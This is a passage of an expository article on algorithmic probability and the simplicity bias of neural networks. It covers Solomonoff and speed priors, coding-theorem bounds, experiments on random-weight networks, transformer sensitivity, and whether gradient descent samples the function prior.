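Alice needs at least 1/ε cats, because Bob can start by putting a fraction ε of the ants on each of 1/ε one-element sets. Even 1/ε cats may not be enough, since Bob wins against four cats when ε is 1/4. A cat that has moved to the set {1} can never reach {2}, so cats can end up where they are no longer useful. On the order of 1/ε² cats are enough. Naming one of (1/ε)² cats takes 2·log2(1/ε) bits, which gives the 2 in the bound. If Alice had a computable strategy that needed fewer cats, such as (1/ε)^1.5, the constant would fall to 1.5.

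Solovay's bound is log2(1/R(S)) bits weaker for infinite sets than for finite ones, because the description of an infinite set has to include a list of times at which estimates of R(S) become reliable. The new proof avoids the list by simulating the random tapes with a delay. When enough tapes have passed some finite set F, the simulation holds their delayed copies at F until a short description has also listed exactly F. If one short description keeps releasing copies of tapes that list S, it must be listing S itself. Otherwise some copies stay forever at a finite subset of S that has no short description. Every set that is hard to describe therefore has a finite subset that is at least as hard to describe and almost as probable.

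### Beginnings of infinite sequences

A milder version of the same difficulty arises when a program must print an infinite sequence of bits and we have seen only the beginning, x. Let M(x) be the probability that a random tape produces an output that starts with x, and let Km(x), the *monotone complexity* of x, be the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log2 M(x) differ by at most a constant. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), he proved only that they differ by at most about 2·log2 Km(x), which is about 20 bits when Km(x) is 1,000 bits.

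Péter Gács disproved the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983), using a game about computer memory. A user requests space for various items, a little at a time, and a server allocates it from memory that can be written only once. Some of each item's space must be in one piece, so that the item has a short address. An item's total space corresponds to M(x), and its largest piece corresponds to the shortest program. With suitable requests, the user can force the server to scatter an item's space over many small pieces.

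The effect is small for binary sequences, as far as anyone has shown. Gács proved that for infinitely many strings, the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length. This function has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it is about 4 for any practical length. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009) raises this lower bound. Levin proved that the gap stays bounded along any sequence random with respect to some computable probability distribution, although the bound depends on the sequence.

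### Using one program instead of the sum

The small gap matters more for prediction than one would expect from its size. To predict the next bit after x, Solomonoff's method compares M(x1) with M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. A simpler method would use only the shortest program for the data so far and weigh each continuation by its own shortest program. Hutter (2003) studied this shortcut in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*.

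The shortcut works well for a computable sequence without noise. It predicts the correct next bit with full confidence except at most Km times, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. With noise, its estimates can stay wrong however much data the predictor has seen. Program lengths are whole numbers, so its estimate of the chance that a 1 follows x, 2^(−Km(x1)) divided by 2^(−Km(x)), is always a power of 1/2, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If the true chance of a 1 is always 3/8, every estimate is wrong by at least 1/8. Rescaling the estimates for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1 produces other values, such as 1/3 and 2/3, but still leaves gaps between the possible estimates.

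These errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that it rains on 40% of days and that each morning one can choose among three options. Going without an umbrella costs 1 if it rains, carrying one costs 2/3 if it stays dry, and staying at home always costs 3/8. Staying at home is best, since either alternative costs 0.4 on average. But the rescaled estimates of the chance of rain can't lie between 1/3 and 1/2. At 1/3 or less, it looks cheaper to leave the umbrella at home, and at 1/2 or more, it looks cheaper to carry it. The shortcut therefore never recommends staying at home, and it pays about 7% more than necessary forever. (The costs are Hutter's; the umbrella is only an illustration.)

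Solomonoff's sum doesn't have this problem. If a program of K bits can compute the true probabilities, the expected total of the sum's squared prediction errors over all time is at most about 0.69·K, plus a constant. Two priors can thus agree closely on every beginning x and still make different predictions, because a prediction is a ratio of two weights, and a constant factor in either weight can change that ratio.

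### Priors that charge for time

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. A prior that matches Levin's Kt, which includes it, gives a program of L bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^(−L)/t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, from 2002, penalizes running time differently. The machine tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, the machine may run for up to 2^i steps. It then draws a random program bit by bit, and each bit halves the step limit. A program of L bits that needs t steps can finish only if the initial limit was at least about 2^L·t, which happens with probability about 1/(2^L·t). The machine must also draw the right L bits, which has probability 2^(−L), so the program's weight is about 2^(−2L)/t.

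Penalizing running time changes which functions are likely. The short search program for a hard function of 20 bits has a weight of at least 2^(−8,000) under Solomonoff's prior. Since it runs for more than 2^1,000,000 steps, its weight is below 2^(−1,000,000) under either of the priors that penalize running time.

Counting running time also weakens the link between a function's total weight and its best implementation. The decoder in the coding theorem reruns all programs in parallel, which may take exponentially long. Consider a fast randomised procedure that uses n coin flips and prints the same n-bit string x for nearly all of the 2^n outcomes. The procedure combined with any one of these outcomes is a fast program for x with about n bits. Together these programs have a large weight, although each one is no shorter than x. If running time is ignored, a short program can try all outcomes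 and print the most common result. But the 2^n runs add about n to its Kt, so by that measure it does no better than a program that stores x.

Hu, Lu and Oliveira, in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, show how hard it would be to rule such cases out. They prove that EXP ≠ BPP if and only if, for infinitely many n, these strings can always be described with a Kt that falls below n by more than any multiple of log n. EXP ≠ BPP means that some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomised algorithm. Proving even this modest saving would therefore settle a question that was still open when they wrote. Near-optimal coding theorems hold for some measures that count time, but only if the decoder may flip coins. With an ordinary decoder, nobody has shown that a function with large total weight must have a single implementation with comparable weight.

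### An upper limit on complex functions

A circuit of limited size or a network with a fixed architecture can't run arbitrary programs, so the coding theorem doesn't apply to it directly. One half of the theorem survives in a weaker form. Let K(map) be the length of the shortest program that describes both the implementation prior and the map from implementations to functions. If there are finitely many implementations, as there are when each weight has limited precision, then

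K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + K(map) + O(1).

The proof constructs a program for f. This program uses the description of the map to run every implementation on every input and calculate the probability of each function. It then assigns each function a codeword whose length is −log2 of its probability, rounded up. Kraft's inequality guarantees that a prefix code with these lengths exists. Finally, the program uses the codeword for f, which is stored in the program, to look up f and compute it. For the threshold unit, the codewords have two bits for constant 0, three for constant 1 and five for each of the other eleven functions.

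Rearranged, the bound limits how probable a complex function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(K(map) + O(1) − K(f)).

If the map and the fixed parts of the program take 10,000 bits, then a function of 20 bits whose shortest program has a million bits has a probability of at most 2^(−990,000). By the same bound, if a random implementation computes f one time in a thousand, f has a program of about 10,010 bits. The bound is uninformative for the threshold unit, because the truth table of any function of two bits is only four bits long.

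The bound allows a simple function to be improbable. Suppose the implementations are truth tables. Each function of 20 bits then has one implementation and a probability of 2^(−1,048,576), whether it is constant 0 or a random table. This prior satisfies the bound but has no simplicity bias. A simple function can even have probability zero. The hard function of 20 bits has a program of at most 8,000 bits, but no circuit with at most 30,000 gates computes it, so its probability is zero under every prior over such circuits.

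Whether simple functions are guaranteed a high probability depends on the language. If f has a description of L bits in a language with unrestricted padding, then P(f) is at least 2^(−L), and −log2 P(f) lies between K(f) − K(map) − O(1) and L. These limits are close only if the language can describe f almost as briefly as a general-purpose language can. The hard function shows that describing a function as a circuit sometimes takes far more bits.

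Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis turned the upper bound into a practical estimate in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018). Since nobody can compute K, they replaced it with a measure C(x) based on how well a standard compression method shortens x, and used the formula

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·C(x) − b),

where the constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. They tested it on several maps from science and engineering, including the one from RNA sequences to the shapes into which the molecules fold, and found that the most frequent outputs were simple. The formula is not a theorem, because a compressor can miss patterns. For example, the binary digits of π have a short program, but a standard compressor can't shorten them, so C(x) is large even though K(x) is small. A map that often printed those digits would break the formula without violating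 the bound on K. Like the bound on K, the formula sets only an upper limit, and an output can be simple and still be rare. (Which functions are frequent for neural networks with random weights is a question for experiments.)

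## Which functions do random network weights favour?

One can estimate which functions are probable for a neural network by drawing random weights many times, working out which function each draw computes, and counting how often each function appears. This only works for networks small enough that the same function appears repeatedly.

### Ten billion random networks

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a table of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

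In the experiment, some functions appeared again and again. With up to ten billion draws, and the functions ranked by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about

1/(r·ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(88.7·r).

The most common function therefore appears about once in 90 draws, and the hundredth about once in 9,000. If the formula holds down to the last rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although no experiment can reach most of those ranks. The choice between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution for the weights, and the spread of either distribution, made very little difference.

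The common functions were also simple, by a measure based on data compression.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

The measure comes from Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, whose methods underlie ZIP files. It scans the table from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred before. For example, the function that copies the last input bit has the table 010101…01. The first word is 0, the second is 1, and the third is the rest of the table, because it only repeats what came two places earlier. The version used in these experiments averages the number of words over a forward and a backward scan and multiplies the average by log2(128) = 7, so this function scores 21. Constant functions score 7 by convention, and a random table, with about twenty words, scores about 140.

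The table for the parity of the seven bits has 13 words and scores 91, well over halfway to a random table's score. Yet a program for parity is hardly longer than one for copying the last bit. The table is also simple to build, by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Lempel-Ziv detects only exact copies, so it misses most of this pattern.

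A low score implies a short description, but a high score may only mean that the method missed a pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a related objection to treating such experiments as evidence about K: any predictor that someone can run corresponds to a computable description length, and K isn't computable. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that there is "nothing fundamental about LZ". They found similar correlations with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for a function and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

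The experiment is also too small to test K directly. A program can store any 128-bit table, and changing the programming language can shift K by hundreds of bits. The results show that random weights favour functions that are simple in several correlated senses, but K can't be separated from the other measures at this size.

In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The labellings that occurred often again had low complexity, measured here by estimating how many inputs lie close to a boundary between classes.

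### Perceptrons and lopsided tables

Part of the bias has been proved for the simplest network, the perceptron. A perceptron without a bias term outputs 1 when w1·x1 + … + wn·xn is above 0. Let t be the number of input vectors for which it outputs 1. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that if positive and negative weights are equally likely, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

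The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose n = 2 and the sizes are 3 and 1. The weights (3, 1) give t = 3, (3, −1) give t = 2, (−3, 1) give t = 1, and (−3, −1) give t = 0. In general, t is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size exceeds that of the negative weights. Different sets of negative weights have different total sizes (barring exact ties), so each sign pattern gives a different t. All 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, so all values of t are too.

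Far fewer functions have extreme values of t than middle values. For n = 7, only constant 0 has t = 0, so it has the full probability of 1/128. Seven perceptron functions have t = 1, averaging 1/896 each, and many more share the 1/128 for t = 64. Random perceptrons therefore favour individual functions with lopsided tables, which Mingard and colleagues describe as having low entropy. Such functions have short formulas, because a formula can list the few exceptions. The theorem shows that a bias exists, while the bound on P(f) only limits the form a bias could take. The same paper proves that, for very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for lopsided tables.

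Lopsidedness and simplicity are different properties, however. Copying an input bit is simpler than taking the parity of all the bits, but both give tables that are exactly half 1s. In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) solves a model in which a function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its table. The model is a network of logic gates, each computing a random function of all the values in the layer below. With two inputs, two gates and an output gate, there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the gates. Of these, 680 give constant 0, 216 give AND, 168 give XOR, and 168 copy the first input. Fink presents the result as Occam's razor, but the model doesn't favour copying an input over XOR, even though copying needs only a wire. Real networks do more to favour simple functions. Among perceptron functions with t = 64, Mingard and colleagues found that some were much more probable than others,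 and that the probable ones included simple tables such as 0101….

### Order and chaos

These results don't show that the bias helps a network to learn. One way to test this is to weaken the bias and see whether learning suffers. This is hard with ReLU networks, whose bias barely changes with the spread of the weights, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh units in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

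In a deep tanh network with small random weights, the difference between two similar inputs shrinks from layer to layer, so they usually get the same output. This is called the *ordered regime*. With large weights, most units output values close to −1 or 1, and a slight change in the input can flip a unit from one to the other. Differences then grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs get unrelated outputs, which is called the *chaotic regime*. ReLU units don't saturate at an upper limit. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number rescales its output but doesn't change the sign, which decides the class.

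The experiment again used Boolean functions of seven bits. The network had ten layers of 40 units. A parameter σ_w set the spread of its Gaussian weights and ranged from 1 to 8. The researchers drew 10^8 settings for each value of σ_w. At σ_w = 1, the probabilities resembled those of a ReLU network. The preference for simple functions weakened as σ_w rose.

At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so each of these functions had a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), and 10^8 draws would probably miss them all. Most draws produced complex functions because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K.

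A preference for simplicity must therefore be strong enough to offset this growth. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is roughly what happened at σ_w = 1. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), each function of complexity 20 is 2^72 times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so together they are 256 times as probable as all the functions of complexity 20.

 

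To test the effect on learning, the researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, networks that started at σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those that started at σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks most often learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

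Fully connected tanh networks trained on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 also made more errors as σ_w and the number of layers grew. Changing σ_w alters the course of training as well as the prior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prior completely. Mingard and colleagues add that the prior, combined with the data, predicts the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. (How closely training follows the prior in general is disputed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.)

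### The architecture's preferred complexity

The pattern extends beyond tanh networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a grid of inputs. When a network has two inputs, its outputs form a greyscale picture. They measured the complexity of the outputs by Lempel-Ziv and by how much of them consists of high-frequency waves or high-order polynomials. The measures agreed closely.

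ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. Width had no effect on complexity. A network built to have no preference for low frequencies produced pictures that looked like white noise. It could be trained but was practically useless.

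An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, showed a similar pattern. With random weights, it produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex.

A preference for simplicity can also be a handicap. In one task, a network had to determine whether the sum of a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, taken modulo M, was at most M/2. A ReLU network learned this for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs, while some networks with other activations succeeded once the scale of their signals was tuned. Programs for the three tasks differ only in the value of M, so the tasks have nearly the same K. But they differ greatly for the ReLU network, because a smaller M makes the answer alternate more often as the sum grows.

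A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm to design the activation function for each task. For image classification, the algorithm produced activations nearly identical to ReLU and its smooth relative GELU. For several other tasks, it found activations that favoured more complex functions and performed better.

### Narrow teachers

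Buzaglo and colleagues prove a guarantee for one kind of simple function. Suppose a narrow "teacher" network computes f, and we draw random weights for a wider "student" of the same depth. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and every unit has its own scaling factor. Then

−log2 P(f) ≤ log2(Q) · Σ (d*_l·d*_(l−1) + 2·d_l),

where the sum runs over the layers, d*_l is the width of the teacher's layer l, and d_l is the width of the student's. The first term is roughly the teacher's number of weights, and log2(Q) is the number of bits per weight. The second term is the price of switching off the student's spare units, and it grows only in proportion to the student's width.

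If the student is the earlier network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the teacher has ten units per hidden layer, the sum is 612, which matches the earlier count of parameters to fix. With 16 allowed values, or four bits per weight, f has an effective complexity of at most 2,448 bits, so P(f) is at least 2^(−2,448). Storing the whole student takes 46,008 bits. By the formula for guess-and-check, about 17,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. If the student's hidden layers grow to 1,000 units, its parameters increase 88-fold to about a million, but the bound on effective complexity rises only sevenfold, to 16,848 bits.

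The guarantee depends on a narrow teacher existing. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with an error of about 25% on ImageNet, the bound would be informative if the labels came from a teacher with a twentieth as many channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters in total. Nobody has checked whether such a teacher exists. The theorem also measures simplicity by network size, and a function that a short program can compute may still require a wide network.

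### Short programs with little volume

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the perceptron theorem, has offered the identity function as a counterexample to the idea that every function with a small K occupies a large volume of weights. The identity function outputs its input string of bits unchanged.

Symmetry makes the identity function, which copies its input unchanged, very improbable under random weights. Consider a fully connected network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, whose weights in each layer are independent draws from the same distribution. Relabelling the inputs only reorders the first layer's weights, which doesn't change their probability. The identity is therefore exactly as probable as any function that copies the bits in a scrambled order. There are 1,000! ≈ 2^8,529 orders, each giving a different function, and the probabilities of these functions add up to at most 1. So the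 identity has a probability of at most 2^(−8,529), whatever the network's depth, width or activation function.

Most of the scrambled orders need programs of about 8,500 bits, while the identity needs only a few characters. The choice of programming language can't explain a difference this large, and the prior doesn't reflect it at all. A program needs to contain the copying rule only once, but the network's weights must be right for each output separately.

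Skalse also notes that, as a result, a network trained to copy binary numbers won't reliably copy even numbers if its training data contain only odd ones, whose last bit is always 1.

A similar argument applies to palindromes. A test for 1,000-bit palindromes compares the first bit with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Relabelling the inputs can turn this into a test with any other pairing of the bits, and there are about 2^4,262 pairings. The palindrome test therefore has a probability of at most 2^(−4,262).

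One explanation is that a feedforward network can't reuse a procedure, so random weights don't favour functions with short programs that repeat the same steps many times. That fits the hard function of 20 bits, which has a short program and no small circuit. It doesn't fully explain these two cases, because the identity needs no gates and the palindrome test needs only 999. Both require a particular wiring, and random weights in a fully connected network don't favour one wiring over another.

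In an architecture that applies the same few weights at every position, those weights have to encode the copying rule only once, so the probability of the identity function no longer falls as the string gets longer.

Choosing weights by a different rule might also help. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. This can't hold for every architecture, since in the fully connected network the identity and its scrambled versions also have the same minimum norm.

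### Parity and other sensitive functions

The symmetry argument doesn't explain why parity is hard for transformers, because parity stays the same when the inputs are relabelled. The difficulty comes from parity's high sensitivity. The *sensitivity* of a function on an input is the number of single bits whose reversal changes the output. It is always n for the parity of n bits and always 1 for FIRST, which returns the first bit. For MAJORITY, which reports whether more than half the bits are 1, it is zero on most inputs but large when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, and it averages about √n.

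A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so a single bit of a long input usually has little influence. Layer normalisation can restore that influence by dividing a position's internal values by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is very small. A transformer can compute parity this way, but the standard deviation has to be tiny, and a slight change in the weights usually makes it larger.

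Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose a transformer's outputs are 1 and −1, and we shift its weights by a tiny random amount. On long inputs, the mean squared change in its output is at least about the average sensitivity of the function it computes divided by the input length, less a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity this bound is close to 1, the same error as answering 0 every time. Transformers that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated in weight space and occupy little volume.

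Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The effect of small weight changes grew steadily with input length for parity but hardly at all for MAJORITY or FIRST. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions, and the functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the originals.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. The number of these inputs grows at least polynomially with length if the network is wide enough for its depth. Neither parity nor FIRST has any such inputs, so the weights that keep computing either function as the length grows without limit have zero total volume. Neither program length nor average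 sensitivity predicts this result for FIRST, which has about as short a program as a function can have and an average sensitivity of only 1.

The theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs but doesn't specify a minimum length. In the same paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned FIRST and MAJORITY at moderate lengths but failed on parity. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Practical networks add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and Kövér and colleagues show that with this constant, no fixed transformer in their model can compute any non-constant function, including MAJORITY, with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths. For inputs of realistic length, the experiments are better evidence than these asymptotic results. In the experiments, most inputs to randomly initialised transformers had sensitivity near zero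 under all four initialisation schemes tested.

Parity becomes much easier if the transformer can write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, combining the previous answer with one new bit each time. Each step therefore has low sensitivity, however long the input is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, small changes to its weights had little effect even for inputs of around 300 bits.

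## Does training select a function or an implementation?

Training always ends with a particular implementation. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, where the loss measures the network's errors on the training data. The loss depends only on the function, but the direction and size of each step depend on the weights, so the route through weight space can affect which function training produces. If training were guess-and-check, the route wouldn't matter, because the function prior and the data would determine which function it produced.

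### One function, different gradients

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let f(x) = abx, and compare the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which both compute f(x) = x. Suppose the only training example is that input 1 should give output 2, and the loss is ½(ab − 2)². Both settings have a loss of ½. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, is

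((ab − 2)·b, (ab − 2)·a).

This is (−1, −1) at (1, 1) and (−0.1, −10) at (10, 0.1).

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. With a step size of 0.01, the first model moves to (1.01, 1.01) and computes about 1.02x. The second moves to (10.001, 0.2) and computes 2.0002x, so it has almost finished after one step. With a step size of 0.1, the first model moves to 1.21x and then approaches 2x. The second jumps to 11x, then to about −71x, and diverges. Both models computed the same function before training, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the function alone.

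If the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant during training. The first model then ends near (1.41, 1.41) and the second near (10, 0.2). Both still compute the same function, because only one slope fits the single example.

When the data leave a choice, the starting implementation can decide the final function. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the same model exactly for several inputs, where f(x) = a·(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …). Take two inputs and a single training example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. Their formulas give the following results for three starting points that all compute f(x) = x1:

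| Starting a | Starting (w1, w2) | Function after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.01, 0) | about 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | about 1.65·x1 + 0.35·x2 |
| 0.01 | (100, 0) | about 2·x1 |

All three fit the example, but on the input (0, 1) they return about 0.5, 0.35 and 0. When a is large, the w's change quickly and the model goes straight to the nearest function that fits. When the w's are large, a changes quickly, and changing a can only scale the function the model started with.

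Kunin and colleagues also trained wide ReLU networks on data generated by a narrow one. They varied the ratio between the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights while keeping their product fixed, which leaves the starting function unchanged. The test error still depended strongly on the ratio, and was lowest when the weights were small overall and the outgoing weights were larger than the incoming ones.

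Unlike rescaling, some forms of redundancy don't change the course of training. If two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, their gradients differ only by the same reordering, so plain gradient descent on the same data keeps their functions identical at every step.

### Flat and sharp minima

Rescaling also affects a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks should be trained to reach *flat minima*, settings of the weights around which the loss stays low over a wide region. The weights at a flat minimum can be recorded less precisely, and so in fewer bits, and a network with a shorter description is usually expected to overfit less.

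Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that flatness, as researchers usually measure it, can differ between networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is a² + b² at any setting that fits the example. That is 4 at (1.41, 1.41), about 100 at (10, 0.2) and about a million at (1000, 0.002). All three settings compute 2x, so they make the same predictions on any test. Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature can be rescaled into another that computes the same function and has arbitrarily large curvature.

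Measuring flatness by volume fails in a different way. Dinh and colleagues considered the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a small margin of its lowest value. Unless one layer's weights are all zero, this region contains infinitely many rescaled copies and has infinite volume, so every such minimum is infinitely flat by this measure. Comparing the volumes that different functions occupy therefore requires a prior over the weights, such as a Gaussian, or a limit on their size.

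*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. That agrees with the rescaling argument, but neither result shows that flatness is irrelevant to training. Dinh and colleagues construct their sharp minima by hand, and gradient descent may never settle in one. Gradient descent with step size η can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 20 for a step size of 0.1, which explains why the model that started at (10, 0.1) diverged.

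A limit on curvature can rule out whole functions as well. If the training example asked for a slope of 12, even the flattest implementation, with a = b, would have a curvature of 24, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 couldn't settle on that function.

### Simple functions or simple programs?

Furman (2026) proposed in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. In a January 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Artemy suggested speaking of simple *functions* instead. Artemy argued that a network with its weights filled in is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length, so training can't be a search for a short one. Artemy added that performance on new data depends only on the function, so a lookup table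 for modular addition and a trigonometric method do equally well if they compute the same function.

Furman replied that an "effective program" sits between the weights and the function, and that talking only about functions leaves it out. Furman compared a network to an FPGA, a chip with a grid of generic logic blocks that an engineer configures. Every configuration takes the same number of bits, but some leave most of the chip idle and amount to a small circuit. Similarly, dead units and redundant weights can make a large network equivalent to a much smaller one. Gradient descent also works only from the current network and the settings close to it. It has no access to the short program that makes a function simple, and two networks with the same function can train differently.

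The two-weight model supports the last point, but it doesn't show that the effective program makes the difference. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by two constants in turn. It would be odd to call them different programs, yet with a step size of 0.1 one converges and the other diverges.

Spare units raise the same problem. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 3 and the target is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose graph gets steeper at x = 1. Consider two networks that both start by computing ReLU(x):

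ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − 5)

Both networks have one working unit and one spare, so their natural effective program is the same. In the first network, the spare unit is on for inputs above 1, and raising its outgoing weight lowers the loss, so training can use it. In the second, the spare unit is off for every input and its outgoing weight is zero, so the slopes of the loss with respect to its weights are all zero and gradient descent never changes them. The second network therefore can't fit the bend, because a single unit isn't enough.

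Furman describes this sort of trap in reply to another commenter. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't change the function, the gradient in that direction is zero, and training has trouble escaping. That makes the exact weights matter even more than the effective program does. The middle layer may still be useful for describing the finished network, if someone can define it. Furman concedes that a definition is far from obvious and looks for one in singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient.

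Artemy's point holds for a network that nobody will train further, because its accuracy on new data depends only on its function. Artemy then asked whether one could treat training as drawing random weights conditioned on the data, which would make the function prior decisive. Furman thought there was a good chance that this is "like 80% of the story" but gave two kinds of function for which it fails.

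One is the pseudorandom functions, which have modest circuits but look random to every fast test. A large enough network can have such a circuit wired into its weights, so the function has some prior probability, and a learner with unlimited time could find it from a moderate number of examples. Gradient descent that runs for polynomial time can't, because its success would distinguish the function from a random one. (Guess-and-check would fail too under the same time limit, so no experiment could show the two methods disagreeing here.)

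The other example is a parity of k unknown bits out of n. With k = 3 and n = 50 there are 19,600 candidates, and 20 random examples are almost always enough to single out the right one. Gradient descent gets little information from each example, and by another commenter's account it needs on the order of n^k steps, or about 125,000. The same commenter recalled an experiment where a network had to compute the parity of k simple image classifications. It stopped learning at around k = 4 when trained only on the final answer, but could reach about k = 20 when the training also rewarded correct intermediate answers.

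Furman also mentions results in which what a network learns early affects what it can learn later. Bayesian updating has no such effect, because the posterior does not depend on the order in which the data arrive.

### Does training sample the function prior?

How much of the story the function prior accounts for is partly an empirical matter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

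- P_SGD(f | S), the probability that a network with random starting weights arrives at f when trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the examples.
- P_B(f | S), the probability that guess-and-check arrives at f, which is P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit.

They counted two networks as computing the same function if the networks' yes-or-no labels matched on every item in a test set. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment, usually stopping as soon as a network made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. Sampling P_B directly would have taken far too long, so they estimated it with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks exactly and wide ones approximately.

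The two probabilities were close across several architectures, four variants of SGD, and image, film review and radar data. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of them. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main reason trained networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings has a smaller but measurable effect.

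A factor of ten between the two probabilities is hard to see on a scale that spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it can determine which of two functions training usually finds. The comparison also covers only functions that training found, so it misses any function that is probable under the prior but that gradient descent can't reach. Even if the two probabilities were equal for every function f, training could still favour some implementations of f over others.

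Chiang and colleagues proposed the related *volume hypothesis* in 2022. The hypothesis is that, among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise badly. If so, any reasonable search would tend to find one that generalises well, whether or not it uses gradients. Later experiments have produced mixed evidence.

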